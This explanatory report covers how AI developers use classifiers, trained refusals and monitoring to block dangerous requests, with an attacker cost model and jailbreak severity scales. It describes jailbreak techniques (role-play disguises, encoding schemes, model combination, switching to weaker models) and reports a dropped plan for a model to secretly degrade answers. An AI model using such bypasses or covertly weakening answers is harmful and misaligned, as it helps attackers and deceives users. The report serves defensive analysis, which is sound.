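# Uneven AI safeguards: which hazards, models and products classifiers protect

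## How AI companies block dangerous requests

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Chemistry information from a model can help a student pass an exam, but some of the same information could help someone make a nerve agent, so developers add safeguards. For the most serious hazards, they now rely heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and block or flag dangerous content.

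Classifiers use computing power and block some harmless requests, so developers choose where to run them. A company might screen for biological weapons but not for fraud, or protect its strongest model more heavily than its cheapest one. A safeguard's coverage is the set of hazards it screens for and the models and products it runs on. If coverage is uneven, someone who fails to get a dangerous answer from one model or product may get it from another.

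### The path of a request

Up to five safeguards can act on a question about growing bacteria typed into a chat app, and the first depends on who is asking. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some classifier blocks after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security in place and has followed the usage policy. Looser safeguards for verified users are called trusted access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, in which its model Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.

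Next, the input classifier reads the prompt before the model responds, scores it for harmfulness and blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, also trained their input classifier to stop prompts meant to set up a code with the model. Such a code could make the answer unreadable to any safeguard that checks only the answer.

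If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. This training works even when every other safeguard is switched off. OpenAI measured the jailbreak scores in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the model without the full set of production safeguards. Trained refusals vary widely in strength, even within one company. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship two months earlier, refused 59%.

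An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is being written. It rescores the answer at every token (a word or a piece of one) and can cut it off mid-sentence, provided the surrounding software stops the output when the classifier flags it. During the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues received one report that seemed to show their system had been beaten outright. They traced it to a deployment flaw that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

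The last safeguard checks stored traffic after the user has received the answer. Because no one is waiting for a reply, a company can use slower and more accurate classifiers than it could in real time, within privacy and data retention limits. Anthropic treats this offline monitoring as a backstop. It can reveal tricks that users have found and show how often the real-time classifiers fail. OpenAI's automated review also looks for patterns across conversations that would not be visible in any single exchange. Once a company knows of a weakness, it can repair the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a repair time of 1 to 10 days in many cases, and weeks or months where an attack exposes a more fundamental weakness.

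Real systems do not always separate these parts so clearly. OpenAI runs two of its three GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals during generation and can stop an unsafe answer.

### Why a refusal differs from a block

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, an AI homework tutor might be trained to give hints but never full solutions, and a pupil might get the solutions anyway by asking it to play a forgetful professor reading the answer key aloud. If the same approach works for nearly every exercise, it is a universal jailbreak. For dangerous subjects, Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make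 a weapon would need correct answers at many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

A refusal comes from the model's own training, so a prompt that persuades the model to answer gets past it. A block comes from a separate system, which can stop an answer that the model was about to give in full. For example, a pupil who claims to be a professor can persuade the model to give a full solution, but the claim would do little against a second system that checks only whether a full solution is being sent to the pupil. An attacker facing both safeguards has to get past them with the same words.

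Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection helped, using a random tenth of the queries from their attack tests. They counted an attack as a success if the answer had at least half the detail that a model without refusal training would give. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against that unrestricted model. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% seems low for a model that refuses almost nothing. They write that this is likely because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Such heavily disguised questions may also have given the model little to refuse, so the sample probably understates how much refusal training helps against more direct attempts.

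The two layers also differ in how easily a company can change them. Refusals are part of the model, so they apply wherever it is used. A classifier runs alongside the model, so the company can retrain it, remove it for one customer or leave it off a product without changing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

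Some deployments rely only on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, while others also use classifiers. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under the company's baseline standard, ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a standard that requires stronger protection against misuse and theft, and added classifiers for a narrow class of weapons information. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain such weapons. Models that fell clearly short of that level did not need the classifiers. Anthropic also exempts some manually vetted users from the real-time classifiers on models that do need them.

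### Training a classifier from written rules

The classifiers for Opus 4 started from a document that Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, which lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to allow and forbid. Their example for chemical weapons allows listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. It forbids content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, or scaling up their production. The list includes allowed content to keep the classifier from blocking too much.

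The researchers then generated training data with a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote questions in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and they prompted a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also added ordinary harmless material. They then further trained two existing language models on all this data, one to judge inputs and one to judge outputs.

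The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge an answer before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*ₖ), the probability that the complete answer is harmful (*y* = 1) given its first *k* tokens. Training pushes each estimate toward the correct label for the full answer. The training method gradually shifts from using the current estimate to using the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, where the system cannot reverse a decision to cut off an answer.

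Sharma and colleagues ran two tests of the approach. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. This was partly because the prototype was extremely cautious. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat app, which is too much for a commercial product.

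The second test used a version mild enough to deploy, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet against ten chemical-weapons questions. The researchers built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. This large effect was measured on one hazard and a fixed set of attacks, and people who can adapt are harder to stop. Anthropic reported that in a separate public challenge with eight chemical-weapons questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them on all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work.

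*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that works in two stages. A low-compute check of the model's internal signals screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that reads the question and answer together. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

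Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

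### False positives, safety margins and fallback

Much dangerous knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A classifier can judge only the text of a request, and a vaccine researcher's question may be worded just like a poisoner's.

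Classifiers miss some harmful requests (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives). For example, a biology classifier might block a patient's request to explain blood test results.

Some of these blocks are deliberate. A developer can set a classifier to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin, which may include a request for help testing a website's encryption for a research project. Anthropic classes such testing as low-risk dual use. It expects its Fable 5 classifiers to allow many requests of that kind, but still blocks a large fraction of them. Anthropic says the margin also reduces the harm from jailbreaks, because a weak one may unlock only the harmless requests inside it. Developers can later change what a classifier blocks. For Fable 5, Anthropic first blocked nearly all biology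 queries, then rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier on it.

After blocking a request, the system can either refuse to answer or pass the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. In August 2026, for example, a pharmacy student who asked Fable 5 a toxicology question could get the reply from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less able to help a malicious user. The student still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. Protection then depends on how much the weaker model can do and on its own safeguards.

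### Hazard domain, model tier and surface

Where a classifier runs depends on the hazard domain, the model tier and the surface. A hazard domain is a class of misuse that safeguards treat as one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model tier is a model's place in a company's range by size, price and capability; Anthropic's range runs from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. A surface is a way of reaching a model, such as a chat app, an API (the interface through which other software calls the model), a batch endpoint (which takes many requests at once and returns the answers later) or a partner company's cloud service.

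An imaginary company with two hazard domains, two models and two surfaces already has eight decisions to make:

| Hazard domain | Large model, chat app | Large model, API | Small model, chat app | Small model, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Cyberattacks | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

This company could truthfully say that it has classifiers against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but neither would screen requests from a customer who calls the small model through the API. The only safeguard there would be the model's own refusals. Such gaps may exist because the company wrote no constitution for a hazard, judged the small model too weak to help an attacker, or did not connect the classifier to every surface. Two cells marked "protected" can also have very different safety margins,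 and requests from an account with trusted access may go unscreened in either.

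## When a gap in coverage helps an attacker

An unguarded model helps an attacker only if it can do something useful that the attacker could not already do. For example, a scammer who writes fluent English gains nothing from a model that can only correct spelling, even if no classifier screens the requests. An unguarded stronger model may help the scammer a great deal, but how much depends on which other models the scammer could use instead.

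### The attacker's choice

An attacker might be able to jailbreak a company's flagship (its most capable model), jailbreak an older model or use a small one. Each of these is a route, and its net value to the attacker is

*U* = *pV* − *c*

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the value of the help and *c* is the cost of getting it in money, time and effort. The attacker takes the route with the highest net value, and gives up on AI if no route is worth more than it costs. *V* counts only what the help adds to the search engines, textbooks and other tools that the attacker already has.

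In a hypothetical example, every attempt succeeds, so *p* = 1. The flagship's help is worth $100,000 to the attacker, the older model's $60,000 and the small model's $2,000. Bypassing the safeguards costs $5,000 for the flagship, $5,000 for the older model and $100 for the small model. The company then strengthens the flagship's safeguards, which raises the cost of bypassing them to $150,000. Later it does the same for the older model, raising that cost to $70,000.

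| Stage | Flagship's net value | Older model's net value | Small model's net value | Attacker uses | Help denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards everywhere | $95,000 | $55,000 | $1,900 | Flagship | $0 |
| Flagship protected | −$50,000 | $55,000 | $1,900 | Older model | $40,000 |
| Flagship and older model protected | −$50,000 | −$10,000 | $1,900 | Small model | $98,000 |

The new safeguards make the flagship model not worth attacking, but they reduce the help available to an attacker by only $40,000, because the older model still provides $60,000 worth. Protecting the older model as well brings the total reduction to $98,000.

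A similar limit holds for any numbers. Call the best route's net value *U*₁ and the next-best route's *U*₂. If a company closed the best route completely, the attacker would move to the next-best one and still have *U*₂, or nothing if *U*₂ is negative. The most that a safeguard on the best route can cost the attacker is therefore

*U*₁ − max(*U*₂, 0)

In the example, this is $95,000 − $55,000 = $40,000.

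Strengthening the flagship's safeguards further would not raise this limit. Once bypassing the flagship costs more than $45,000, its net value to the attacker falls below the older model's, and the attacker switches. The other $105,000 of added cost matters only if the company also protects the older model, because a flagship that cost $50,000 to bypass would then be the attacker's best choice again. Protecting only the older model would not have reduced what the attacker could gain.

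A safeguard can also make an attack less likely to succeed or make the model's help worse. If attacks on the flagship still cost $5,000 but succeeded only half the time, the flagship's net value would be $45,000, and the attacker would again switch to the older model. Disguises like those that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores would reduce *V* even when the jailbreak worked.

Real attackers differ too much for one set of numbers to describe them. Help that is worth thousands of dollars to a novice may be worthless to an expert, and a well-funded group might be willing to pay $150,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises AI developers to state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers ranging from novices to advanced hacking groups. Costs can also fall sharply if one person spends weeks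 finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, where everyone else can get it for free.

### Capability gain and the severity of a jailbreak

Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with a jailbroken model than with tools already available, including weaker models. In the example, a flagship jailbreak gives the attacker $100,000 of help, but the gain is only $40,000 because the poorly protected older model would already provide the rest. Nobody can put reliable dollar values on help with a real cyberattack, so developers compare capabilities instead.

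Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5. It wants the model's classifiers to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. When many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it.

The same comparison became important in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find vulnerabilities that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could find too. The industry had no agreed way to describe how serious such a jailbreak was. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes:

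| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take the attacker? | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn a known jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
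| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and breadth roughly correspond to the value of the help in the formula above. Discoverability corresponds to the cost of the help, and ease of weaponization corresponds to both the cost and the probability of success.

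The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. If there is any gain, the other three scores count in full, so the rating can change greatly depending on whether reviewers see a slight gain or none.

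Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two imagined cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when it is assumed that no other tool can. In another, a present-day model finds it, when every scanner can too. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but the jailbreak counts as more serious in the 2021 cases. In the present-day case the capability gain is zero, so the level is CJS-0.

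Other scores do without a baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25*BV* + 0.15*BM* + 0.3*RT* + 0.3*FD*)

*BV* and *BM* are the shares of tested companies and tested models on which the jailbreak works. The other terms cover how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every company's models gets four of the ten points for that alone. On Anthropic's scale, working on many models could lower the score, because help that an attacker can get from many models adds little to what is already available.

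Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws, and some critics expect the scale to have the same faults. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a severity score needs context, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. It also notes that the US government has stopped using CVSS scores to set its deadlines for fixing flaws, partly because the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

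It is also unsettled who should score jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group to the companies whose models are being graded. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to have its own process for assessing jailbreaks. So far, the industry has kept the lead. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gain.

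### The case for matching safeguards to capability

If an attacker gains little from a weak model, a company has reason to put its strongest safeguards on its most capable models. In the example, guarding the small model better could deny the attacker at most $2,000 worth of help, while ordinary users would have more requests wrongly blocked. Anthropic follows this reasoning in its scaling policy, which sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections.

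Skilled staff are also limited. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Spreading those people across every model it sells would have left fewer for the one with the most dangerous abilities.

Some rules on model theft use a similar comparison. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires certain protections for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The requirement covers only models at least as capable as some open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than a free one.

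### Displacement and its limits

The main risk of this approach is displacement, in which an attacker moves from a protected route to a less protected one. An older model may fall below the threshold for strong safeguards and still provide much of the help, as in the example. The alternative may also belong to another company, and FAR.AI found large differences between developers in the cost of breaking their safeguards. An attacker wants the most useful model they can break with the resources they have. This may not be the easiest model to break, which in the example is the small model and also the least useful. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", is therefore too simple if "weakest" means easiest to break.

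When companies measure their models' risk against competitors' models, each company's gap can look harmless. Suppose that a second company sells an equally capable flagship, which also costs $5,000 to bypass. If only one company strengthens its safeguards, the attacker switches to the other flagship and loses nothing. Each company could conclude that its model adds no risk, although together they could deny the attacker $40,000 of help. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' safety policies, found that several measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still treated what to compare a model with as an open question.

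An attacker gains little from displacement when the alternatives are much worse. If the older model's help were worth $10,000 instead of $60,000, protecting the flagship alone would deny the attacker $90,000. Such large differences are most likely on long tasks where a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete the task about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it about 11% of the time. Two models that seem fairly close on short questions can therefore differ greatly in value to an attacker who cannot spot the mistakes.

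An attacker who switches models may have to rewrite software built around the first one and find a new jailbreak. In the example, moving to the older model would not be worthwhile if this work cost more than $55,000. But a new attacker has nothing to rebuild and can start with whichever route is least protected.

Identity checks can let vetted professionals use capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users. The blocked work includes penetration testing, which is paid work attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses. An attacker who wanted Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, would have to deceive Anthropic during vetting or break into an approved partner's account.

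Detection matters most when an attack takes many attempts. In late 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average with Gemini and 71 with Astra. If each attempt also carried a hypothetical 2% chance that the company notices and closes the account, the attacker would succeed before losing the account about 74% of the time with Gemini and 41% with Astra. An attacker could open new accounts, though, and no AI company can watch a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

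### Misjudged capabilities

Matching safeguards to capability also requires a company to know what its models can do. If the small model's help in the example were really worth $50,000, an attacker shut out of the two larger models would get that much help from a model the company had left almost unguarded.

Estimates may be too low because attackers can get more out of a model than its testers did, for example by training it further. OpenAI tried to allow for this before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models. Even then, it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Anthropic instead left room for error by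 strengthening Opus 4's safeguards before it had shown that the danger was real.

A capability estimate also depends on who the attacker is. On the draft CJS scale, capability gain depends partly on whether a jailbreak helps cybersecurity experts and not only novices. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic was concerned about help for non-experts. A jailbreak that taught thousands of beginners to carry out simple cyberattacks could do considerable harm and still score low on capability gain.

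### Several models together

An attacker can also combine models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing models one at a time misses an important risk. A capable model may refuse harmful requests, while a weaker one may accept them but lack the skill to carry them out. Each seems safe alone, but an attacker who uses both may succeed. The capable model can contribute without being jailbroken or producing anything harmful.

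Jones and colleagues found that combining models of the time, including several versions of Claude 3, raised success on tasks ranging from manipulative tweets to computer code with deliberate security flaws. The largest gain was on the flawed-code task, where Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded together 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus. Success generally rose as either model improved, and the researchers expected the problem to grow as models got better. The exact rates are less certain than the large difference between 3% and 43%, because the researchers used an AI model to write the programming problems and another to grade the results.

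Reviewers measuring capability gain can miss this kind of help if they compare a new model only with each existing tool separately. In the invented example, suppose that harmless answers from the flagship made the small model's help worth $30,000 instead of $2,000, at a total cost of $1,000. The attacker would still get $30,000 of help despite strong safeguards on the two larger models. A company that considered the small model by itself would count only $2,000 of help.

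This seems to be a strong argument for guarding small models too, but better safeguards on a company's small model would help only if it were clearly more useful than the free alternatives. The weaker models in the 2024 experiments were all open-weight, so an attacker refused by the small model could download a substitute. The company could instead restrict what its flagship model answers, but the requests involved look harmless, and many legitimate users make the same ones.

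Looking for suspicious patterns across many requests may work better than judging each one separately. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which cites the 2024 paper, is part of later research on attackers who hide their purpose. A developer that looks for patterns across requests still sees only those sent to its own models. If the attacker does the openly harmful part of the work on a downloaded model, the developer's records will contain only the harmless part.

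## Which hazards the classifiers cover

A developer can catch dangerous requests, whether individually or as part of a pattern, only in the hazard domains it screens. In May 2025, Anthropic's new classifiers covered one group of weapons. By June 2026, the classifiers on its strongest public model also covered cyberattacks, attempts to copy the model, and some AI development work. By September 2026, OpenAI's strongest model had classifiers that blocked requests related to biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

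### The narrow start in May 2025

ASL-3 called for classifiers only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within that category, Anthropic aimed to block long chains of instructions that would take someone through making a weapon and add to what people could already do without a language model. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although the classifiers might sometimes do so. It also did not aim to stop jailbreaks that were not universal.

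Opus 4 was trained to refuse requests for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but the ASL-3 classifiers did not cover them. This followed from Anthropic's scaling policy, which at the time concentrated on the most dangerous categories of weapons.

In practice, the classifiers seem to have focused mainly on biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic described its earlier classifiers as blocking "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries" and did not mention the other three kinds of weapon. But the classifiers also covered chemical weapons, since Anthropic's researchers had tested the method on chemical-weapons questions.

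### What Fable 5 added

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Blocking cyber requests was fairly new for the company, as Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked them. Anthropic wanted the new cyber classifiers to cover more than break-ins because Fable 5 could carry out several stages of an attack by itself, such as scouting a network, finding a flaw and moving from one machine to the next.

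Distillation is an unusual hazard because no single answer does any damage. A company might send Fable 5 a million ordinary programming problems and train its own model on the solutions. Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries this way, and it worried that someone could release the copies without safeguards. An attacker could then use a copy to get nearly the same capabilities without facing Anthropic's classifiers.

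The safeguards also cover a fourth domain, the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models. The launch announcement did not list it, but Anthropic described its safeguards in the model's system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release. At first, these safeguards worked differently from the others. Under the original plan, quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users would not see that a safeguard had acted, and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, the system would make the answer less useful, for example by rewriting the prompt or steering the model's internal signals. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

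The secrecy would have made it very hard for outsiders to check coverage. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether Fable 5 had failed at the task or Anthropic had weakened the reply.

Radiological and nuclear weapons were missing from the June announcement too. Anthropic called the new classifiers an extension of its earlier ones, which suggests that it had not dropped coverage of those weapons, but it did not say so.

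### Why Anthropic widened the biology classifiers

Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer trusting the narrow list of weapons questions. In 2025 it had worried mainly about people with a basic scientific education, but it had since become concerned about well-resourced groups that might want help with highly risky research. Its models had also become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic illustrated the second reason with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Although Anthropic had not trained its models specifically for the task, the strongest of them did better than AI systems built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous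 virus. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result shows growing skill but is far from showing that a model could design such a virus.

The two kinds of attacker correspond to two thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic still kept the wider biology safeguards on the model.

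The evidence about CB-2 was mixed. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model had supplied much of the missing expertise. But in separate tests, experts in biological and chemical defence found that the model rarely produced new ideas, and reviewers caught guessed doses and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. None of the experts rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

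Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.2's underlying model in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would put a model over the threshold. The complaint is weaker for biology coverage because Anthropic did not wait for a model to reach CB-2 before widening its classifiers.

Anthropic at first accepted blocking nearly all of biology so that it could release Fable 5 sooner to users outside the field. On August 7, 2026, it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could then explain symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work.

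The narrower classifier still blocks far more than the weapons questions blocked in 2025. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A chemist designing a heart drug can trigger the classifier without mentioning a weapon. Anthropic says it covers such work because sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several governments probably still run programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons.

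### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic did not try to block all of cybersecurity, because defenders need to search their own software for flaws. It instead trained the Fable 5 classifiers to sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published with examples:

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware and other malicious software; sabotage of power or water systems; taking stolen data off a victim's devices | Block |
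| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing; writing exploits; security tests of industrial, telephone or payment systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | People use it more for defence than for attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems; research on the dark web; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
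| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs; training courses | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

An exploit is a program or method that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend, such as taking control of the machine.

A request's category depends on whom the work helps, so closely related tasks can fall into different categories. Writing or debugging malicious software is prohibited, but taking it apart to learn how it works is benign, because defenders do this after an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly practise some of the prohibited techniques, such as avoiding detection by security software, but it prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

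Vulnerability research is the hardest area in which to draw a line, because it can help both a bank's engineers fix a flaw and thieves exploit it. Anthropic agrees with the common view among security experts that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and notes that the US government shares this view. It still blocks automated exploit writing, partly because attackers can use a public report or security update to work out the underlying flaw.

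At launch, Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 depended on whether other widely available models could find the same software flaw. This is difficult for a classifier to judge because a request shows which program the user wants to examine, but may not show how well hidden the program's flaws are or whether those models could find them.

Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule, which lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Claude Opus 5 follows this rule and otherwise has the same safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic extended the rule to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Source code is what programmers write, and a compiled program is the version that computers run and customers usually receive. A company's own engineers normally have the source code, but an outsider may have only the compiled program.

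The new rule is probably easier to apply, because a classifier can usually detect which kind of code a user has supplied. But the rule separates attackers from defenders less well for open-source software, because anyone can download the source code. An attacker can ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in a popular open-source program, just as its maintainers can. Anthropic's policy also lets the model write an input that demonstrates a flaw, such as one that crashes the program. The policy still blocks the model from turning that crash into a working attack, so the attacker would have to do that alone or with another model.

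### What the cyber classifiers leave out

Anthropic says its cyber classifiers do not cover several activities that overlap with cybersecurity, such as fraud and scams, cheating in games, solving CAPTCHAs, and general financial crime, including theft from cryptocurrency wallets. For example, an email that installs malicious software on a pensioner's computer falls under prohibited use, but an email that persuades the pensioner to transfer money to a stranger is a scam, which the classifiers do not cover, even though the victim may lose more money to it.

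Other protections may still apply to the scam. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities on this list and that it does not consider others harmful. It does not specify which activities belong to each group, so outsiders cannot tell from the list whether a classifier screens for fraud.

Trained refusals cover many more hazards than these classifiers do. Anthropic tests its models' refusals in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy, including illegal drugs, eating disorders and targeted violence. In production, it adds offline monitoring and real-time checks of the model's internal signals. For many ordinary harms, the most likely obstacle is therefore the model's own training, backed by some monitoring.

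The classifiers still covered the same main domains when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards make Fable suitable for all users. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also lists chemistry. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The product page does not mention distillation or AI development, but a product page need not list every safeguard, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic removed the safeguards in those two areas.

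### OpenAI's two areas

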